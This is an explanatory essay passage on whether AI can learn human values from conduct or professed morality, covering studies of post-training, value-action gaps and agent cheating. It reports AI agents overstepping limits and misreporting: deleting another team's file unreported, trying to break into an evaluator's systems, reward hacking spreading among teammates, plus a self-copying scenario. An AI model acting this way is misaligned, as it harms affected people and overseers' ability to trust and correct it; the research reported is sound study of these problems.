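Skalse and Abate prove that any error about the discount rate or about what a person's actions lead to, however small, can have this kind of effect. A wrong estimate of the noise in her choices is harmless by comparison. If α were 2 instead of 1, the gap between smoking and abstaining would shrink to about 0.69, but smoking would still rank higher.

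Skalse and Abate ask what could go wrong if every reward function is possible, while Chan and colleagues measured average performance with at most a few dozen possible reward functions. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between these results and Chan and colleagues' finding that a rough model is often good enough. A program doesn't have to assign the smoker a pleasure of 91.39 and a penalty of 100, and one that avoids extreme numbers would be less likely to make this mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some reward functions might help, provided that the true one isn't among them, but knowing that would already require a fairly good idea of what people value.

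### Combining statements with behavior

Skalse and Abate also suggest using other kinds of data, and several researchers have done so. For example, *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) combines people's comparisons of options with demonstrations of what to do, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both to learn value systems. More data makes some explanations less plausible, but a program still needs an assumption about how each kind of data relates to what people value.

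People's explanations could also show why they value something, which a reward function leaves out. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A reward function can give each of these a number, but it can't represent that one depends on the other. If the vaccine stopped working, Miriam would no longer want it, but a program that had only the two numbers might keep booking her appointments. Miriam could explain the dependence in one sentence, whereas a program that relied on her behavior couldn't learn it until the vaccine failed.

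In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes learning from the differences between what people do and what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both but different biases affect each, then any difference between a person's actions and her approval must come from bias, and a program could disregard it. The smoker fits this well, since she discounts the future more when she acts than when she gives her opinion. Martin accepts that programmers would still have to specify what counts as a bias, but hopes they would have to specify less.

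The proposal would miss any bias that affects both actions and approval. A man who looks down on women may treat them badly and approve of doing so, and the program would record this as one of his values. The program could also find bias where there is none. A Californian who buys eggs from caged hens but votes to ban such eggs may, on the public-good explanation, want to keep both choices, and a program that corrected either one would overrule her.

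## Do language models reflect professed morality or actual conduct?

Sammy Martin's proposal requires a record of both what people approve of and what they do. The text that language models learn from contains a lot of both, and a base model is trained only to predict that text, so its training doesn't favor one over the other. Post-training rewards highly rated answers, and raters may prefer answers that show people as they ought to be. If so, post-training could shift a model's picture of people from the values they practice toward the values they profess.

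### Predicting moves in games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this by having 120 pairs of models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. Each pair was a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value every round. In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product to a buyer, who may remember being cheated in earlier rounds. In a third game, players haggle over a price. The other two games have fixed payoffs, and one of them is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

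For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the game so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word, such as "accept" or "reject". They checked how closely these probabilities correlated with what people did. After they dropped pairs that gave unusable answers or predicted badly, 235 comparisons remained, and the base model's probabilities correlated more closely with people's decisions in 213 of them. They also tested the models on games that people played only once and on choices between lotteries.

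| | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with fixed payoffs | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the repeated games. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history with each other, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

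Base models won about five to one even when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so the wording of the prompts doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to predict what a human would do made no difference either, so the post-trained models weren't simply describing how they themselves would play.

These counts don't show how much better the base models were. Among the largest models, the typical difference in correlation was .36 in bargaining but only .11 in the repeated games with fixed payoffs. Models from the same family also share much of their training, so the 235 comparisons are not independent. And the people were playing against AI models, although they either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible.

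### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models normative, meaning that they are better at predicting how people should act than how people do act. But "should" can refer to game theory or to everyday morality. In game theory, the standard recommendation is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In everyday morality, people should be fair, keep their word and cooperate. These standards conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which few people would consider a good moral example.

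The researchers measured only how close predictions were to equilibrium, and only in the one-shot games. They did not rate how fair or kind the predicted moves were. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at .41 and base models' predictions at .28, while people's actual choices correlated with it at .62. Post-trained models may do badly in repeated games because they overestimate how fairly or kindly people behave, but this is an inference. They might instead overestimate how cleverly people play, or give too little weight to earlier rounds. One test would be whether the models' errors lean toward forgiveness, for example by predicting cooperation from players who in fact retaliated.

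The moral reading does have a plausible mechanism behind it. A common form of post-training raises the scores of a model's answers while penalizing it for moving too far from the base model. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer x would be

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a cheated player will retaliate and a 40% chance that she will forgive. If forgiveness scores one point higher and β is 0.5, the odds of forgiveness rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its predicted probability becomes 83%, even though the people in the game haven't changed. Raters mostly judge how a chatbot treats its user, not how it predicts a stranger's next move, so the size of this effect depends on how far training on the first carries over to the second.

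### Beyond games

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader collection, with transcripts from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, the post-trained model gave a lower probability to people's actual responses than its base model did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But the effect has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

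Moral approval probably explains only part of this. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where there is little to approve or disapprove of. Even training models to process images reduced the match with people slightly. Some of the loss may come from rewarding correct answers, since people often give wrong ones, and some from further training of almost any kind. But Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on people's choices in experiments, and it predicted behavior in new tasks better than its base model did.

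In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite. They asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant one no better than guessing that every answer was equally common. The best post-trained model scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9. Post-training improved predictions most on questions that nearly everyone answered the same way, and made them worse on those that divided people most evenly.

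The studies may differ partly because the researchers got their predictions in different ways. Hu and colleagues took next-word probabilities from base models but asked post-trained models to state percentages, because post-trained models did much worse with next-word probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies a similar problem, in which a model might correctly report that 60% of people choose A but still choose A almost every time when it answers as one of them. Shapira and colleagues used next-word probabilities for both kinds of model, so their post-trained models might have done better if asked for percentages. But this can't be the whole explanation, since post-trained models outperformed base models on lotteries and one-shot games under the same method.

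Hu and colleagues also found that the models predicted stated opinions better than choices in moral dilemmas and lotteries. However, the researchers describe these choices as hypothetical, and an imagined choice can differ a lot from a real one, as the Cambridge and Ghent experiments showed. The finding therefore doesn't establish that models predict people's professed values better than their actual conduct.

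### Three questions about reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines moral verdicts and conduct separately. Six post-trained models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read short stories in which someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models then answered yes or no to one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it?

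On average, the models rated reporting as right in more than 90% of cases but predicted that people would report in only about half. The predicted rate fell as the relationship with the culprit became closer. When the culprit was a best friend burgling a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that people don't do it, out of loyalty. When the models were asked what they would do themselves, they again answered that they would report in more than 90% of cases.

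So these models distinguish what people approve of from what people do, and the question determines which of the two they describe. Their answers about what they would do themselves follow their moral verdicts, but a model that says "I would report it" may not do so.

The study gives little reason to trust the models' predictions of conduct. For its human check, four people judged in 80 scenarios whether someone *should* report the crime. Their answers don't show how often people actually report their friends, which might be well above or below half the time. Four versions of OLMo, an open model, predicted reporting rates ranging from 11% to 78%. All four were post-trained, so comparing them doesn't show what post-training changed.

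### Why did the whistleblower do it?

A model can predict an act correctly and still overestimate how good the motive was. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments he never gave. Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Google's Gemma 4 12B rated possible motives from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of 867 people.

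When Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated his desire to help others about one point higher than people did, and his self-interest about one point lower. It also rated his wish to harm or humiliate others 0.5 to 1 point lower. It rated his sense of duty higher if he went to the authorities or the press, but not if he stayed within the clinic. Four Claude models showed broadly the same pattern.

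The gap was wider when nobody supplied a list of motives. For a similar story about an insurance employee, 201 people explained his actions in their own words. Depending on what he did, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. The model can evidently attribute malice, but it rarely does without a stated reason. In free text, though, it mentioned duty less often than people did and concern for others more often, so its higher ratings for duty may depend on duty being on the list.

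Post-training might have taught the model to leave malice out of its answers even when its internal activity represents it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained a linear probe, a simple detector, to recognize each motive in that activity. They used 70 everyday events, each written in four versions with different motives. They then compared the probe's reading just before the model answered with the rating the model gave. The table gives the figures for Bauer reporting to the authorities, on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state an opposite motive.

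| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The small differences for self-interest and intent to harm could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the model was hiding a low opinion of Bauer. But the levels of duty and concern for others in its answers were much higher than those the detector found. The detector can miss anything it didn't learn to recognize from its 70 events, and Wu and Shi could look inside only this model. They also tried the matching base model, but its ratings varied too little to show whether post-training had added the extra duty and concern.

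The human ratings, like the model's answers, are guesses about the motives of Bauer, a fictional character, and not a record of conduct. If people are too cynical about whistleblowers, the model's kinder answers could be closer to the truth.

### Too agreeable, too rational or too harsh

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate people, which makes such errors easier to spot. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025), eight models played the members of chat groups. The simulated members were more cheerful than people in real chats, disagreed less and repeated each other more. With one of the models, the mood kept improving as the groups grew from five members to 32. The real chats were between paid strangers, who are probably politer to each other than most family members are, so the contrast with ordinary life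 may be even greater.

Language models also predict that people will act more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models predicted which of two gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at .94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, whereas people's real choices correlated with that rule at .48. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes a similar result for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, in a game where players try to guess what others will guess.

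Language models and people both overestimate how rational others are. When GPT-4o and human participants inferred a stranger's preferences from his choices, their answers correlated at .97, and both treated him as more rational than people usually are. A model can therefore agree closely with people about human nature and share their error.

Models don't always give a flattering picture of people, however. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 871 people how observers would react when someone broke a social rule, and how they should react. People expected strangers to do nothing 60% of the time. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. When asked how observers *should* react, the models moved further toward confrontation, while people still favored restraint. The models therefore matched neither what people expected nor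 what they approved of, though the study did not observe real reactions.

Models can be a narrow record even of professed morality. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with those of Reddit users on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The models' verdicts matched the users' when users agreed with each other, but matched much less closely when users were divided. The ten values the models mentioned most in their reasons, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2% for the ten that people mentioned most.

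### Close matches

Some studies find that models behave very much like people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists one in which GPT-3.5 closely matched people in bargaining, but also one in which it cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that in a set of economic games, a model's answer was, on average, more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer.

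That result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 60% of people split some money evenly, and the other 40% choose 40 different amounts, with 1% choosing each. A model that always splits evenly matches 60% of people, while a randomly chosen person matches only about 36% on average. The model scores as more typical than a real person, although it never behaves like the other 40%.

Language models can match a group's average behavior without matching how its individual members behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated players of a repeated cooperation game varied less than real ones and responded differently to their neighbors' cooperation and defection. Such a model might still be useful for estimating how often people cooperate overall, but it would be a poor guide to who retaliates and against whom.

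### Text, raters and questions

What people write could produce an idealized picture even without raters. Bian and colleagues found that professionals such as engineers and teachers make up 52.2% of the occupation mentions they counted in books, but only 10.4% of the world's workers. Farm and elementary workers make up 1.7% of mentions and 40.2% of workers. The characters the models invented were skewed in the same direction. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing has a similar effect, because it removes people's mistakes from the text before a model learns from it.

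Raters may then strengthen tendencies that the model learned from text. Bian and colleagues found that in two sets of ratings used for post-training, the preferred answers were more positive in tone than the rejected ones, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) shows how the two causes can combine. The components that make Llama 3.1 8B go along with an opinion already exist in the base model, but the strongest have more than twice as much effect after post-training.

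The paired models of Shapira and of Binz are the best evidence that post-training matters, because both models in a pair started from largely the same text. But post-training includes example answers and rewards for correct reasoning as well as ratings, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of what raters reward. Post-training also affects different models differently. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama models more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norms.

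How researchers prompt a model can affect its answers as much as professed morality or actual conduct does. When GPT-4o did not reason step by step, the correlation between its predictions and the rational rule fell from .94 to .28. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number lay on the ideal side of the average, which they interpreted as a pull toward the ideal. But 32 of the 36 spontaneous numbers were between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for calories eaten in a day. When the ideal is zero, as it is for lies or parking tickets, almost any small number would seem to be pulled toward the ideal.

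Their other experiment avoids this problem. They invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, along with a statement that glubbing was either good or bad for health. The model reported the average accurately in both cases, but when the researchers asked for an example, the first number it gave was shifted toward the healthier side. So the model could report what people did, but whether it did so depended on the question.

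To separate the three causes, researchers could train one copy of a base model on people's ratings and another only on correct answers, then ask all three models the same questions in several forms. They would also need records of what people did when it required a sacrifice. Many such records exist for games with small payoffs, but few exist for decisions like reporting a friend to the police.

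## Do language models act on the values they state?

When researchers asked language models whether they would report a friend's crime, the models nearly always answered yes. How much developers can achieve by training models on what people say and approve of depends partly on whether models act on such answers. A model trained this way might learn to describe good conduct without behaving well. But it might learn both, since a language model also acts by writing text, such as a command that deletes a file.

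The value-action gap is the difference between a model's stated values, which are its answers to questions, and its enacted values, which are patterns in its choices in concrete cases. Measuring this gap therefore doesn't require assuming that the model cares about anything.

### Stating a value, then choosing an action

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) built a test called ValueActionLens around 56 values, such as equality, loyalty and social power. They placed each value in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work in India. In each setting, they asked a model how far it agreed with the value, and separately asked it to choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

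The seven models' choices matched their statements in 81% to 86% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. That is much more consistent than chance. Because about three quarters of all answers favored the value, two unrelated sets of answers would have matched about 63% of the time.

The study's main score makes the gap look larger. It is

2m / (2m + x)

where m is the number of cases in which the model rejects a value both times, and x is the number of mismatches. The score ignores cases in which the model accepts a value both times. Suppose a model has 15 mismatches in 100 cases. If it rejects the value both times in 10 other cases, it scores 20/35, or .57. If it does so in only 2, it scores 4/19, or .21, although it contradicts itself just as often. Something like this happened with GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored .56 and .18 but had mismatch rates of 15% and 19%.

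Some of the mismatches are also doubtful. In one case about work in India, a model rejected social power but then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as valuing social power, but a manager with no interest in power might do the same. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% correct, so labeling errors could explain a good part of the gap.

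### Ranking values twice

A model that endorses both privacy and truthfulness may still have to choose between them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, a method for measuring which values a model prioritizes. The researchers drew 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They first asked models to choose between every pair of values, for example by asking which was more important to uphold.

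They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing the fraud would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Telling the truth counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers converted these wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. This produced a second ranking of values to compare with the first.

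To compare two rankings of n values, one can use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. The ranks in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Value (invented example) | Rank when asked | Rank from choices | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
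| Care | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Justice | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Creativity | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Privacy | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 26, so ρ is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. This is mostly because of privacy. If we leave it out and rank the other four values again, ρ is 0.4.

The actual correlations between the models' stated and revealed rankings were −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither is clearly different from zero, so the two rankings were roughly unrelated rather than opposed. Privacy again had a large effect, lowering each correlation by about 0.25 by itself, because both models ranked it 14th when asked but first in their choices.

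A model that ranks privacy higher in its choices than in its stated values isn't necessarily contradicting itself, because a general question about privacy leaves out how much is at stake. Someone who ranks protecting people above privacy may still refuse to open a stranger's medical file to prevent a sprained ankle. It can also be unclear which value a choice expresses. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique reads an essay containing a coded cry for help. Chiu and colleagues treat this as a conflict between care and privacy, but a model that doesn't report the essay may just be following its instructions.

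### Comparing models with people

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people the same kind of test in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Their dataset, VALACT-15K, uses 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In one, a mother is upset that her ex-partner, without consulting her, plans to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend. Two language models wrote possible responses, each meant to express one of ten basic values. The researchers then arranged these into four-option questions. For example, the mother could insist on being consulted in future, or propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed.

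Ten models and 55 Americans answered these questions and a standard questionnaire about their values. Of the Americans, the researchers kept only the 47 who passed enough attention checks. The correlation between stated and enacted values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so the study gives no good reason to think models are less consistent than people.

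The models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher and matched people's average choices just as closely, although individual people differed widely. One explanation for this agreement is that some advice suits these situations better. For example, proposing a meeting is sensible whether or not one ranks the value behind it highly. If so, the weak link between stated values and choices may partly reflect which problems people bring to Reddit.

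Ignorance of which actions express a value explains little of the gap between the values models state and how they act. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the option that best expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) looked only at altruism. On a questionnaire, 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average. They then advised a friend in 17 situations, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it all, and recommended the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and altruistic advice 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice was altruistic 85% of the time, slightly above its self-rating of 81%.

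The 12-point average gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. The first is a self-rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted so that 1 is 0% and 7 is 100%. A model that gives itself this rating hasn't predicted that it will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. The survey of ethics professors had a similar problem when it compared ratings of generosity with percentages of income. Advice to a friend is also a poor measure of the adviser's altruism. In one scenario, the friend can swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and telling him to wait may be cautious rather than selfish.

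### Does reasoning first close the gap?

Models might contradict their stated values because they answer too quickly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether reasoning first helps. For each request for advice, a model stated which of ten values a good answer should encourage or discourage. It then wrote a reply, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Other models identified the values in the reply. A score of 1 would mean that these matched the stated values perfectly, and random labels would score about 0.30.

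| | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models and slightly better in the other. This resembles weakness of will only loosely, because a model can mention a value in its reasoning without concluding that it should act on that value. GPT-4o often mentioned power and achievement in its reasoning and left them out of its reply, but deliberation normally involves considering some things and setting them aside.

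The scoring also penalizes short replies. If a model states that an answer should encourage security but its reply doesn't mention security, that counts as a mismatch, even if nothing in the reply conflicts with that value. The result is still good evidence against assuming that visible reasoning makes a model's advice fit its stated values. Chiu and colleagues similarly found that more reasoning made little difference to models' choices in dilemmas.

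### When a model may answer "it depends"

LitmusValues doesn't let models answer "it depends" when asked whether privacy or justice matters more, though a thoughtful person might say this. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) therefore repeated the test on 24 models with "equal" and "depends" as options. Models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of the direct questions. The rankings exclude these answers.

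Allowing neutral answers to the direct questions, while still forcing a choice in the dilemmas, raised the correlation in many models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from making models rank values they don't consistently rank. More capable models also tended to have higher correlations under this method, though only 16 models had a capability score.

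When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many correlations fell to around zero or below. Some models gave a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma, which left few decisions for calculating a ranking, so the drop doesn't show that the models became less consistent. We therefore can't judge the size of a model's value-action gap from a single correlation without knowing which answers the researchers allowed.

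Mahajan and colleagues also tried adding each model's stated ranking of values to its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This made a few models more consistent but made others, including all the Claude models they tested, less consistent. Reminding a model of its stated values is therefore an unreliable way to make it act on them, although training might work better.

### Answering about an act and doing it

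All these tests compare one kind of answer with another. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, an earlier study by Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, does the same. It found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed general moral values but contradicted them when judging particular cases. Such comparisons don't show whether a model that chooses to report a fraud or give away money in a story would actually do so.

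Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the behavior of agents, language models running in software that lets them use tools and see the results. They describe a questionnaire in which a model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and is asked whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent at the same company might find the news in one email, among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to notice the email and work out what it meant, and nobody would ask it to choose whether to copy itself. It could do anything its tools allowed, over many steps, with the result of each step affecting the next.

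Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument applies to the dilemmas in LitmusValues, which they name as an example. The hurried seminarians are a similar case, since some of them didn't see that the man in the doorway needed help. A defender of questionnaires can point to the Cambridge shock experiment, in which people's imagined choices came close to their real ones once the imagined situation was detailed enough. More realistic tests might therefore predict an agent's conduct better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that the question is still open.

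### Cheating on real tasks

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records what agents do when they have work to finish. One of its tests gives 20 models 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

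Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The test doesn't measure stated values, so it can't show whether any model acts against the values it states. But all 20 models would probably condemn cheating if asked, and if so, their stated values can't explain why one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another.

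Developers also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. If an automatic check accepts a shortcut, this training rewards the shortcut, whatever the model has learned to say about honesty. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and suggests that the details of training matter a lot. Its 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, comes closest to comparing judgment with conduct in the same episode. The institute gave models hacking tasks with rules about what they could attack, and every model it analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time. A setup error made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own systems.

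When the institute asked about such actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case they didn't act against their own judgment. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. These cases are better candidates for a real gap between stated values and conduct, but a model can raise the question without concluding that the action is wrong. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found a written rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, and these rationales often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

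An agent's cheating rate also depends on its situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which teammates could see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. A model with a rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios may therefore be less honest in a team.

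Vaid also varied the label on the teammate's cheat and nothing else, which tests whether disapproval affects what agents do. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". When it was labeled as rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated.

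## Should AI follow what people profess or what they practice?

Even if developers could train agents to act reliably on a set of values, someone would still have to choose the values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow, each of which requires different evidence about people.

| Target | The AI does | Main evidence |
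|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | My literal words |
| Expressed intentions | what I mean by my words | My words, their context and how people normally talk |
| Revealed preferences | what my behavior shows I prefer | My choices |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | My choices or statements, corrected for error |
| Interests | what is best for me | Research on well-being, and what people say makes life go well |
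| Values | what it morally ought to do, by my standards or society's | Moral judgments |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. A program trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. An AI that understood what its user meant could still help him do something foolish or cruel. Better information might prevent the foolishness, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. An AI devoted to its user's interests might steal for him.

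Gabriel therefore favors moral principles that combine several of the targets, such as letting people direct AI as they like unless that would harm someone else. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles rather than to discover the true ones.

### The case for conduct

Someone who takes a pay cut to live near her parents gives evidence that she cares about them, and that evidence would be expensive to fake. Her choice also shows roughly how she weighs money against family. A list of her ideals wouldn't show this, because people rarely state how much salary they would give up for an extra visit a week. An assistant helping her look for jobs needs to know how she makes this tradeoff, and if it learns this from her choices, it lets her decide how much each matters.

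Stuart Russell, who set out inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat human behavior as the ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty would give the machine a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off.

Russell didn't assume that every choice shows what a person wants. For example, he wrote that it would have been wrong to infer from the Go champion Lee Sedol's losing moves against a computer that Lee wanted to lose. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) points out that Russell's approach depends on machines working out what people truly prefer, which people have long struggled to do themselves.

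Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an AI can't distinguish people's values from their mistakes by behavior alone. Gabriel raises two more problems with learning values from conduct. People's choices are reliable evidence only about situations they have faced, so those choices are weak evidence of what someone would want in a rare emergency. People also adapt to what they can get. A woman who has only ever found badly paid work may apply for nothing better, and a system that learned from her applications would keep recommending similar jobs.

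### What happens when feeds follow behavior

Social media companies have tried following conduct on a huge scale. Their algorithms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl because the guest evidently likes chips, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

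In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. While she is still interested, each post is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, there is a probability q that she is still interested. There is also a probability p that the post tempts her into reading another one, whether she is interested or not. If she visits at all, then on average

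posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts she reads while interested. The second covers those she reads after she has had enough, which take up her time without benefiting her. The table uses invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Chance that a post tempts her to continue (p) | Posts per visit | Net benefit to her |
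|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Suppose the company sees her visits grow from 10 posts to 14. It may have made its posts more tempting, so that her benefit fell from 5 to 1. Or it may have found posts that hold her interest for longer (a q of about 0.93, with p still at 0), so that her benefit rose to 7. The company can't tell which happened from the length of her visits. If it keeps making posts more tempting for as long as visits grow, it will stop at the point where she gets no benefit, and making them any more tempting would cause her to quit. This could happen even at a company that only wanted to make users happy.

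The model doesn't show how often any of this happens. It also assumes that the user's forward-looking side holds their real preferences, as Carrera and colleagues assumed about gym visits.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. They showed participants the tweets in random order and asked them directly whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

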